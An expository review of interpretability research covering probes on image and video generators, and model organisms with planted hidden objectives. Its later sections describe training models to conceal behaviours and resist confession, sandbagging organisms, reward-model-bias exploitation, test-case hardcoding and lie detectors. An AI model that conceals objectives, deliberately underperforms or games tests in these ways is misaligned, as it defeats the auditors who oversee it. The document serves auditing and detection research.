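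They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context across five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be inserted early. Age and gender could be inserted until about the middle, and accessories such as glasses could usually be added latest. In SDXL, adding an accessory still worked half the time with roughly 41% of the schedule left. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the switch had to be made with about 53% left. The timing also depended on context. For example, hospital scrubs could be added later to a person in a hospital than to one in a street, and a baby could be added later to a playground than to a bus stop.

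These experiments change the prompt, not the activations, so a late switch could fail either because the image is already settled or because the prompt has lost its influence. Some evidence from Stable Diffusion 3.5 supports the second explanation. Yamamoto and colleagues estimated that attention heads in that model contribute less through the text tokens at later steps. An edit to the activations might therefore still work after a new prompt no longer does.

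The best place for such an edit can also depend on the denoising step and the prompt. *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits a single sparse autoencoder across blocks and steps, finds that activity related to a concept shifts from early blocks to later ones as denoising proceeds. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained edits that add spectacles to pictures made by SDXL-Turbo. Editing the early blocks worked for the cartoon lion Simba, but editing the late blocks worked best for Jack Sparrow. A failed edit at one block and step is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

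### Asking questions about activations in plain language

A linear probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance. Yamamoto and colleagues instead trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer open-ended questions about an image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small converter compresses the activations for the 1,024 patches into 64 vectors and inserts them into the language model in place of ordinary tokens. The training data contained 500,000 sets of activations and about 2.5 million question-answer pairs. They trained a separate version of this system for each of denoising steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28.

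Some questions concern details in the prompt, and others concern details that the image model had to supply, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a". At all three steps, the reader answered both kinds more accurately than a vision-language model that was given the image decoded at the same step. It was also more accurate than versions of itself that received no activations or another image's activations, so its answers weren't based on the question alone.

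The reader is still a very powerful probe. Activations carry information about the prompt, and a language model that can recover "a ripe banana" from them can answer "yellow" from general knowledge. The three baselines don't measure how much this inference contributes, because none of them receives the written prompt. The inference can't fully explain the reader's accuracy, because accuracy on the unprompted details tended to rise from step to step while the prompt stayed the same.

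Layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as readable at step 6 as at step 21, which agrees with the early depth probes. Textures, clothing and colours became much more readable later. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that colour is fixed early, because most of the gain for colour came between steps 6 and 13. Also, one study inserted a colour through the prompt, while the other examined colours that the prompt had left open.

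Yamamoto and colleagues also tested the reader causally. They trained a small set of extra weights in the image model until the reader gave a desired answer, for example that the medium was pencil. Another AI model then judged the finished pictures. To keep the comparison fair, they allowed each method the same average change to the image:

| Method | Success, small change allowed | Success, large change allowed |
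|---|---|---|
| Training against the activation reader | 41% | 81% |
| Training against the vision-language model | 16% | 31% |
| Concept Sliders, an existing method | 17% | 76% |

This is good evidence that the reader responds to something connected with the attribute rather than to quirks of the activations. It is weaker evidence about what the original model does, because the training changed that model.

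A second test, which didn't change the weights, used pairs of images generated from the same noise with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. The researchers used the reader to rank 1,375 components of the network by importance. Copying the outputs of the top four components from one image to the other changed the attribute 56% of the time, compared with 7.5% for four random components. Components ranked highly for a different attribute would have been a better control, because feed-forward networks in the early blocks ranked near the top for every attribute and a random choice will usually miss them.

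### Viewing direction beyond the training cameras

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) addressed the confounders that the depth study had left open. The concept was the direction from which a camera views two spheres. Ding rendered the spheres with their centres fixed at the same two pixels as the camera moved, so their positions in the image carried no information about the direction. Their apparent sizes and shadows still changed with the view, so Ding also trained a small neural network to predict the direction from measurements of these alone, without any activations.

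The decisive test compared camera positions close to those in the probes' training data with positions far from them. The table gives the average error, which would be 90° for guessing.

| Source of the prediction | Near the training cameras | Far from them |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5° | 22.3° |
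| Measured sizes and shadows | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Near the training cameras, predictions from the measurements were as accurate as those from the activations, so an ordinary held-out test would not have shown a difference. Farther away, only the probes on activations remained accurate. These probes therefore don't merely reproduce the measurement-based rule, though they may rely on other visual cues. The result also depends on the objects. Far from the training cameras, the error for PixArt-α rose to 67.8° with cylinders and was 94.4° with scanned household objects. Ding points out that the distant cameras were also at unfamiliar heights, and that these data can't separate the effects of distance and height.

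PixArt-α stores the direction largely in two coordinates, which correspond to its cosine and sine. Removing them at block 6 raised the error of a probe on the next block from 7° to 37°. Removing six other coordinates, which together vary at least as much, disturbed the model's output almost four times as much but raised the probe's error only to 9°. Later blocks evidently get much of their information about direction from these two coordinates.

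But Ding couldn't use these coordinates to turn the camera. Holding them at a new value during generation moved the view by at most 7° when the target was 90° or 180° away. Ding then tried changing the partly denoised image along the probe's gradient. This could bring the probe's estimate to within 10° of the target, but the picture kept its old viewpoint and the spheres changed colour.

The second attempt would have counted as a success if the probe's output had been the only measure. Ding attributes the failure to the probe reading only small squares on the spheres. The gradient therefore falls mainly on those squares, while the perspective of the scene depends on the floor, the shadows and the background. The depth probes in Stable Diffusion covered the whole picture, which may be why edits based on them worked. Timing might also have contributed, because Ding's edits started after roughly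 the noisiest fifth of the schedule, by which point the layout in Stable Diffusion is already partly settled.

### Plausible and implausible videos

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) asked whether a video generator's activations can be used to tell if a video is physically possible. They used two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel, which pair possible events with impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes while hidden behind a screen.

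A generator has no activations for a video that it didn't make, so Esmati and colleagues ran generation backwards. The models they studied start from noise $Z_0$ and follow a learned velocity $v$ to a finished video $Z_1$ in compressed form. Starting from a real video, one can retrace the path in small steps:

$$Z_{t_k} = Z_{t_{k+1}} - \Delta t \; v(Z_{t_{k+1}}, t_{k+1})$$

An exact reversal would need the velocity at the earlier point, which isn't known yet. The formula uses the velocity at the later point instead, and the error shrinks as the steps get smaller. The researchers used 100 steps, averaged each block's activations over all positions and frames, and trained a linear probe on these averages.

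Probes on the smallest model, WAN-1.3B, classified 81.27% of single videos correctly halfway along the path, averaged over blocks and both benchmarks. The study's two other generators also did better than V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos, whose smaller version reached 71.36%. Linear probes on the VAE's encoding, which is the generator's input, performed at chance. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the generator itself constructs the signal.

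That goes too far, because a linear probe can miss information that is there. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) took the same kind of encoding and computed the absolute size of the change from each frame to the next. With this one fixed transformation, a linear probe picked the impossible video out of a pair 77.9% of the time. Suppose a vanishing object makes some coordinate jump up in half of the videos and down in the other half. The average jump is then zero and a linear probe cannot detect it, but taking the absolute value makes the jump positive in every video. Black and white discs in Othello-GPT posed a similar problem. On single videos, which are harder than pairs, accuracy reached only 62.1%, even with the original features added. So the generator may well add something, and it at least makes the information easier to read.

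If the amount of change between frames predicts the right answer this well, the probes may be partly detecting abrupt changes rather than physics. Accuracy fell to about 55–68% on IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras. Camera movement would hide such a cue because it changes the whole image from frame to frame, but the scenes are also harder in other ways.

Esmati and colleagues used simulated videos of a thrown ball to probe for numerical quantities rather than yes-or-no labels. Linear probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.99) and its starting velocity nearly as well ($R^2$ of at least 0.88). But both are visible in the frames, so a network that only tracks the ball would encode them without representing gravity.

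### Interventions scored by the same probes

To find out which parts of the generator matter for plausibility, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block at a time while the model generated a video:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, \sigma(h) \odot \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma(h)$ scales it to the typical size of the activation, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. They then ran the new video backwards, applied the plausibility probes to its activations, and recorded how much closer to "implausible" it scored than an undisturbed video from the same starting noise.

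In WAN-1.3B, noise in the first nine blocks had the largest effect, but plausibility was easiest to read at block 22. Esmati and colleagues infer that the model establishes physical structure early and that this structure becomes linearly readable only later.

The experiment can't support much of this. The noise disrupts everything in a block, not just the plausibility signal, and damage to an early block passes through more of the network before it reaches the output. Noise there might damage colour or sharpness just as badly, but the experiment includes no comparison with such a property. The scoring is a bigger problem because the probes were trained on clean benchmark videos and may score a degraded video as implausible merely because its activations are unusual. If the probes track abruptness, so does the measure of the intervention's effect. Ding's spheres show how far a probe's output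 can differ from what is in the picture. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may inherit the probe's biases and that the causal evidence is only partial. Human ratings of the disturbed videos would have been a more independent check.

Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, did use outside tests. They also found that possible and impossible videos are partly separable in the middle layers, using videos with noise added directly rather than through a reversed path. They then trained a plausibility verifier and used it to drop unpromising videos partway through generation and to push the remaining ones along the verifier's gradient. On the benchmarks PhyGenBench and Physics-IQ, the pushes substantially improved physical consistency for one model, CogVideoX-5B. This shows that the signal can help produce better videos, but not that the model relies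 on it without the pushes.

### Failures outside the training distribution

Esmati and colleagues claim in their study's subtitle that video models "know more than they show". The evidence of what the models fail to show comes mostly from earlier behavioural tests. According to Esmati and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2025) that larger video models still failed to extrapolate simple mechanics beyond their training data, and instead imitated the nearest training example. *World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that current generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce physical laws.

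Both sets of results can be true, since a model might encode that a video is odd but have no mechanism for using that information during generation. But the contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the behavioural failures appeared on motions outside the training data, while the 81% comes from probes trained and tested on the same kinds of scene. A model that has learned what familiar motion looks like, but no general law, could produce both results. To distinguish these explanations, one could train a probe on slow balls, test it on much faster ones, and have the same model generate both.

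## Planted objectives and other tests with a known answer

Researchers don't know whether a video generator contains a general law of motion, so they can't check a probe that seems to have found one. Hidden motives are even harder to check. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that evaluating a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field currently lacks them.

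Researchers can get around this by planting the property themselves. They train a *model organism*, which is a model with a known hidden property, such as a secret loyalty, and use it to grade methods for finding such properties.

### Making a model organism

Researchers make most model organisms by fine-tuning (further training) a finished chat model on data about the chosen behaviour. In *transcript distillation*, the data are conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, the data are invented texts that describe the behaviour, such as news articles or test reports, and the model starts to act as described.

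*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, the researchers generated either 3,000 conversations that show it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents about fictional tests of an assistant named PRISM-4. The resulting models often confessed when asked directly, which would have made them too easy to catch. To prevent this, the researchers searched automatically for prompts that led to confessions, had another model remove anything revealing from the replies, and trained the resulting models on the cleaned replies. Confessions became rarer still when the training also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

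### Auditing games

In an auditing game, teams investigate a model organism without knowing what its makers planted. Marks and colleagues ran an early one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained their organism to exploit biases in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that aim. *Diff Mining* (2026) puts the number of biases at 52.

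Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* notes that teams could fail even after tens of hours of work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques in the game. Marks and colleagues also introduced a purely behavioural technique, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

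Four teams are too few to rank the techniques. A team that has learned the answer also can't play again with a different tool.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with ten organisms and one team of investigators. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising, but only after the game had ended and the investigators knew which models were underperforming on purpose. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that these techniques would have won the game. Most of the probes in earlier sections had a similar advantage, because their makers already knew which concept they were looking for and had labelled examples of it.

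### An automated investigator and 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues made the game repeatable in 2025 by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which audited the organism from Marks and colleagues' game. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach with their own agent and a much more varied set of models. They planted 14 behaviours, some of which, such as flattery, show up in many answers. Others are rarer, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained against confession in two ways, which gave 56 models.

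The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and another model counts the audit as a success if any of them matches the planted behaviour. With ten guesses, an agent could always include flattery and succeed on every flattering model without investigating, so the comparison between tools is more informative than the success rates themselves. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

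Three of the behavioural tools change how the agent samples text. *Prefilling* lets the agent write the start of the model's reply, *user sampling* makes the model write the user's message, and *text completion* drops the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, an auxiliary model writes many varied inputs and the agent receives all the results. Another tool, Petri, supplies transcripts from a separate auditing program.

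None of the internal tools was a trained linear probe. Three of them read activations:

- a sparse autoencoder,
- the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to a middle layer to see which words it already favours,
- an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, much like the reader that Yamamoto and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion.

The other two were steering vectors, one for honesty and one derived from text that draws out confessions.

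| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The internal tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model. Averaged over all five tools, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training. After the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

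Tuning may explain part of this pattern, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training. Their main example of sparse autoencoders helping comes from one of those 12, a document-trained model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, in 14 with the activation oracle and in 15 with scaffolded text completion, which does not look inside the model.

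A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent. On a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still asked only general questions about code. Honesty steering was harmful because steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Someone who didn't know what the researchers had planted might have mistaken such a confession for a discovery.

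*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports 59% on the same benchmark for a method that trains models to describe the behaviours they have learned, and 53% for the next-best method. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own method, so the improvement may be much smaller than six percentage points.

### Lie detectors and verified beliefs

The training data show what researchers tried to teach a model, which may differ from what it learned. This matters especially for lying, because a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the words as a reflex. Likewise, when developers try to remove a concept from an image generator, the concept may remain even if ordinary prompts no longer produce it.

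Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For each one, they wrote a system prompt describing a secret and how to deny it, collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt, and had another model tidy them. Finally, they trained the model on these transcripts without the prompt. One organism believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions asked in English.

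They checked the beliefs in two ways. First, they read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Second, because the model had trained on such reasoning and might only be repeating it, they gave some of the organisms new tasks in which the belief matters indirectly. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" needs "allée" if the speaker is a woman and "allé" if he is a man.

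On such tasks, the organisms that hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it 60% of the time with the older Qwen model and 78% of the time with the newer one. In an earlier set of organisms from other researchers, the one trained to believe the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

These checks make the labels more trustworthy, but they would also exclude any lie that leaves no trace in the model's reasoning. *Did you lie?* acknowledges that showing a model believes the opposite of what it said is itself a form of lie detection.

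The table shows the median results of three detectors on ordinary prompted lies and on the new organisms. The "unrelated questions" detector asks the model 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions after a suspect answer, then uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to classify the suspect answer.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
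|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe ("did you lie?") | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

*Did you lie?* concludes that the follow-up probe kept the most signal. This is true by balanced accuracy, which the researchers measured after setting each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of a set of ordinary answers. By AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, the follow-up and instruction-trained probes did equally well. Much of the instruction-trained probe's apparent collapse may therefore come from a cut-off that no longer fits, although its ranking of lies and honest answers also got worse.

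Fine-tuning isn't the only possible cause of the drop. When the researchers gave the original system prompts about the user's gender to models that hadn't been fine-tuned, the instruction-trained probe and the unrelated questions already performed close to chance. These two detectors seem to do badly on this kind of secret however the model acquired it. The follow-up probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is the more likely explanation for its drop.

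A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected answers whose reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

On prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlations between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But every lie in that test followed a system prompt designed to produce lies, so more capable models may simply represent the prompt more clearly. All the organisms have 27 billion parameters, so nobody can yet say whether the trend holds for trained lying.

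### Interventions scored against a known structure

Researchers can also test interventions on known facts, without planting anything. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with the attributes of cities, people, objects, verbs and occupations in Llama 2 7B. Suppose a method identifies one part of the activation for "Paris" as encoding the continent. The experimenter replaces that part with the corresponding part for "Tokyo". If the method is right, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French.

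*Cause* is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as it should, and *Iso* is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. They resemble completeness and intervention selectivity, except that they use the model's answers instead of a validation probe. The overall score is the average,

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

| How the method chooses the part to swap | New entities | New prompts |
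|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to change the target and spare the rest (multi-task DAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| Directions trained to change the target (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Coordinates trained to change the target and spare the rest (multi-task DBM) | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Coordinates trained to change the target (DBM) | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Directions from an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder features chosen by a probe | 48.6 | 46.8 |
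| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components chosen by a probe | 39.5 | 39.1 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) and differential binary masking (DBM) both learn from swaps during training, so it isn't surprising that they do best in a test made of swaps. An edit that does nothing would score about 50, because Iso would be 1 and Cause close to 0. On new entities, only the four methods trained on swaps beat that score.

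No method could cleanly isolate certain attributes. Changing a city's country also tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude were similarly hard to separate. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model stores the attributes in each pair together.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, extended this approach to the steps of a calculation. One of their tasks is addition, where the hypothesis is that the model carries the one, as children learn to do at school:

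1. The model receives 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the carry is 1, and the answer is 42.
2. A second input, 30 + 47, has a carry of 0, because 0 + 7 = 7.
3. The experimenter takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the second input and puts it into the first run.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, while the units digit is still 2. The model should answer 32.

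The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. DAS scored 65% at its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 45% for swapping the whole activation. In Gemma 2 2B, every method scored at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the method failed, because the benchmark's known answer is a correct way to add two numbers, but the model may add them differently.

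DAS usually performed best across the benchmark's tasks. DBM applied to raw coordinates was a strong second, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than raw coordinates.

The benchmark also includes a model with a known structure. Mueller and colleagues specified a *circuit*, a set of components and connections, and trained the model to use it to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They could then check whether a method found the right connections. On ordinary models, they could check only whether a proposed circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour when they replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from another input.

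The two tests ranked methods differently. The method that did best overall on ordinary models, which estimates the effect of each swap from gradients, had an AUROC of 0.71 on the known circuit, while a close variant reached 0.81. A method that performs no interventions also scored 0.71, although on ordinary models its circuits were often little better than random ones. Swapping connections one at a time and measuring each effect exactly scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random guesses. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and that the effects of single swaps may not predict what happens when many connections change together. With only one model with a known circuit, it is hard to tell which ranking to trust.

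### Planted properties and natural ones

A high score on model organisms matters only if the planted properties resemble those that arise in ordinary training. *Diff Mining* cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning makes model organisms unrealistically easy to detect. Training on one topic can leave a trace of that topic in the model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text.

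Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models (about 1 billion parameters) one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they changed part of the data in one of the model's original training stages rather than adding the quirk afterwards.

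They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it. The results varied greatly between models that behaved almost identically, and no training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. The realistic method often made the quirk harder to find. This may be partly because the tools compared each organism with the model it came from. For the realistic organisms, the difference between the two presumably includes the effects of a whole stage of ordinary training, and the quirk is a small part of that difference. An auditor looking for a naturally acquired property would face the same difficulty.

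Quirks were hardest to find in models that had learned them from another model organism's conversations. Training on those conversations is also fine-tuning done after the model's other training, so narrow training doesn't always leave an obvious trace.

Poor training can also make an organism too hard to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe one that its makers had trained to answer "yes" or "no" about whether to buy a car. When an investigator asked for its reasons, it gave none, because it had lost much of its ability to chat. Wang and colleagues argue that a good organism should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce outputs and activations like those of the original model. One of their remedies is to average the weights of the original model, $W_0$, and the organism, $W_{\text{org}}$:

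$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{org}}$$

A smaller $q$ preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour.

In a retest of 19 of the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had made, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). This does not necessarily contradict the finding that realistic training hides quirks, because realism refers to different things in the two studies. One changed how the quirk entered the training data, and the other measured how much ability survived. The correlation also compares organisms with different quirks and training methods, so something other than lost knowledge may have made some of them harder to read.

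Their measure of natural activations counts an organism as less natural if its activations differ from the original model's in a way that reveals the planted behaviour. This is also a problem because it assumes that a property acquired in ordinary training would leave no such trace, and nobody knows whether that is true.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, and instead uses counterfactual experiments to evaluate explanations of behaviour that nobody planted. It scores a tool by how much the tool improves another model's predictions of the results. These experiments show what a model does but not what it believes while doing it, so testing lie detectors would still require model organisms with verified beliefs.

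## What each method can and cannot establish

Most models contain no planted property, so researchers usually have to infer what a model represents from indirect evidence, such as a probe's accuracy or the effect of steering. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have tried to work out which claims each kind of evidence supports, but they still disagree about what counts as a representation and what a successful intervention shows.

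### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, known as the causal ladder. *Association* concerns what goes along with what in observed data. *Intervention* concerns what happens when someone changes something. A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not, by itself, answer a question at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability and use a model's refusal of harmful requests as their main example:

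| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
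| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful request. Which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have made it refuse this request | The same change works on other requests |

Small choices of words often make a claim stronger than its evidence. If a linear probe reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy, then sentiment is decodable from layer 12. Writing that "layer 12 computes sentiment" adds a causal claim that the probe did not test. Similarly, if replacing the output of one attention head changes the model's answer, then the head contributes to the answer in the tested cases. Calling the head "the mechanism" adds two untested claims, that the model needs this head and that no other part could do the same job.

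Joshi and colleagues compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of its evidence for 186 claims from 50 papers. The wording was at a higher level than the evidence in 53.5% of the claims. The rate was highest for papers on circuits (64%) and lowest for applied work (35%).

These numbers depend heavily on how a few common verbs are interpreted. The coding rules place "encodes", "represents" and "computes" at the counterfactual level, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable". Reclassifying 12 claims that rested on such conventions lowered the rate to 47.0%. Language models did the coding, and seven of them agreed only moderately about the level of a claim (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study is better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that half the field's claims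 are exaggerated.

The same paper also incorrectly cites amnesic probing as showing that removing part-of-speech information had minimal effect on BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues found that the effect was large. BERT seemed not to need information about phrase boundaries.

Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations. In the invented model from the first section, steering along a "truth" direction changed the output, but the direction encoded compliance. Joshi and colleagues call this an *identification gap*, because the evidence narrows the explanations to a group but not to a single one. In their example, a feature matches human labels for honesty, but if the honest texts in the dataset are also the formal ones, "formality" fits equally well.

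Adversarial tests don't have their own level on the ladder, because a probe's score on data that separate truth from compliance is still an association. But such a test can rule out compliance as an explanation, which further interventions along the same direction could not do.

Counterfactual claims, the top level, may be easier to establish than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They argue that patching an activation from one run into another usually falls short of a counterfactual, because Pearl's procedure first requires inferring the hidden circumstances of the particular case. That is hard in medicine, where nobody knows everything about a patient, but a researcher studying a neural network has the prompt, the weights and any random numbers used to pick the words. Rerunning the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the same random numbers and one changed activation therefore shows what the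 model would have written.

Questions about a concept raise the same difficulty. Many different changes to the activations could count as making a model "not recognise that the request is harmful", and these changes might lead to different answers. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

### Criteria for a representation

Levinstein and Herrmann borrowed from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding the condition that a system must use a pattern of activations for the pattern to represent something. This is one of three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. As *Representation in large language models* states them, they are:

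- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain some information, and an intervention tests whether the model uses it. No single method tests for misrepresentation, but a probe can provide evidence of it on inputs where the model makes mistakes. Giulianelli and colleagues did something close to this with probes for whether a subject was singular or plural. The probes were wrong more often when the model chose the wrong verb, and correcting the activations fixed some of the verbs. We would expect both results if the model sometimes represented a singular subject as plural and used that representation to choose the verb. Researchers deliberately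 caused such errors in Othello-GPT by editing its activations so that it chose moves for a board that did not match the game.

The misrepresentation criterion is meant to separate representations from mere correlations. *Use and usability* (2026) explains that a state that only carries information cannot be wrong, because an error requires a standard. The paper describes two standards. One comes from the task, which fixes what the state is supposed to indicate, and the other comes from a limit on the format. If only linear decoding counts, for example, even the best linear decoder may misread some inputs, and one can regard these errors as misrepresentations.

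A format limit makes it hard to tell whether the probe or the model made a mistake. If the model behaves as though the probe's wrong reading were true, the mistake is probably the model's.

*Use and usability* also points out that a part of the system cannot use information that never reaches it, however convenient the format. This matters for the choice of layer. An activation in the last layer of a text generator affects only the choice of the next token, so a concept that first becomes readable there cannot have guided the earlier layers.

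*Representation in large language models* accepts criteria much like Harding's information and use criteria but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. According to the paper, Harding included it because correct representations should explain success and incorrect ones should explain failure. The paper objects that success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and someone whose map is accurate only for the highways will do well by staying on them.

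The examples count against that reason for the criterion, but not clearly against the criterion itself. Both maps meet it because both could be wrong about something, and the highway map is wrong about nearly every street. A counterexample would be a representation that cannot be wrong. The paper suggests knowledge, since nobody can know something false. But a state that counts as knowledge could presumably have been wrong in other circumstances, and then it would not have been knowledge.

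Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so an experiment on verb agreement supports a claim only about verb agreement. *Representation in large language models* argues that this is too narrow because a representation should help explain behavior across tasks, just as having a map of Toronto should help explain someone's trips between any two points in the city. A claim about several tasks is more useful, but researchers who make one have to test the same edit on several tasks.

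### Activation patching and the subspace illusion

The main test for use is *activation patching*, in which a researcher replaces part of a model's activations with activations from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
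2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but substitute the stored activation for the component's own.
3. Check the answer. If it is now "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component contributes to recalling where landmarks are.

Patching can also change only one direction, as in the replacement formula from the first section. This is more precise than patching a whole component, but it introduces a new problem.

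Take a component whose activation has two coordinates, $(a, b)$. The rest of the model ignores $a$ and responds to $b$, but $b$ is 0 for every ordinary input. The original run has the activation $(-1, 0)$ and the run that supplies the patch has $(1, 0)$. Replacing the whole activation changes only $a$, so the output stays the same. Patching along the direction $(1, 1)$ gives

$$\tilde h = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{(1,1)\cdot(2,0)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

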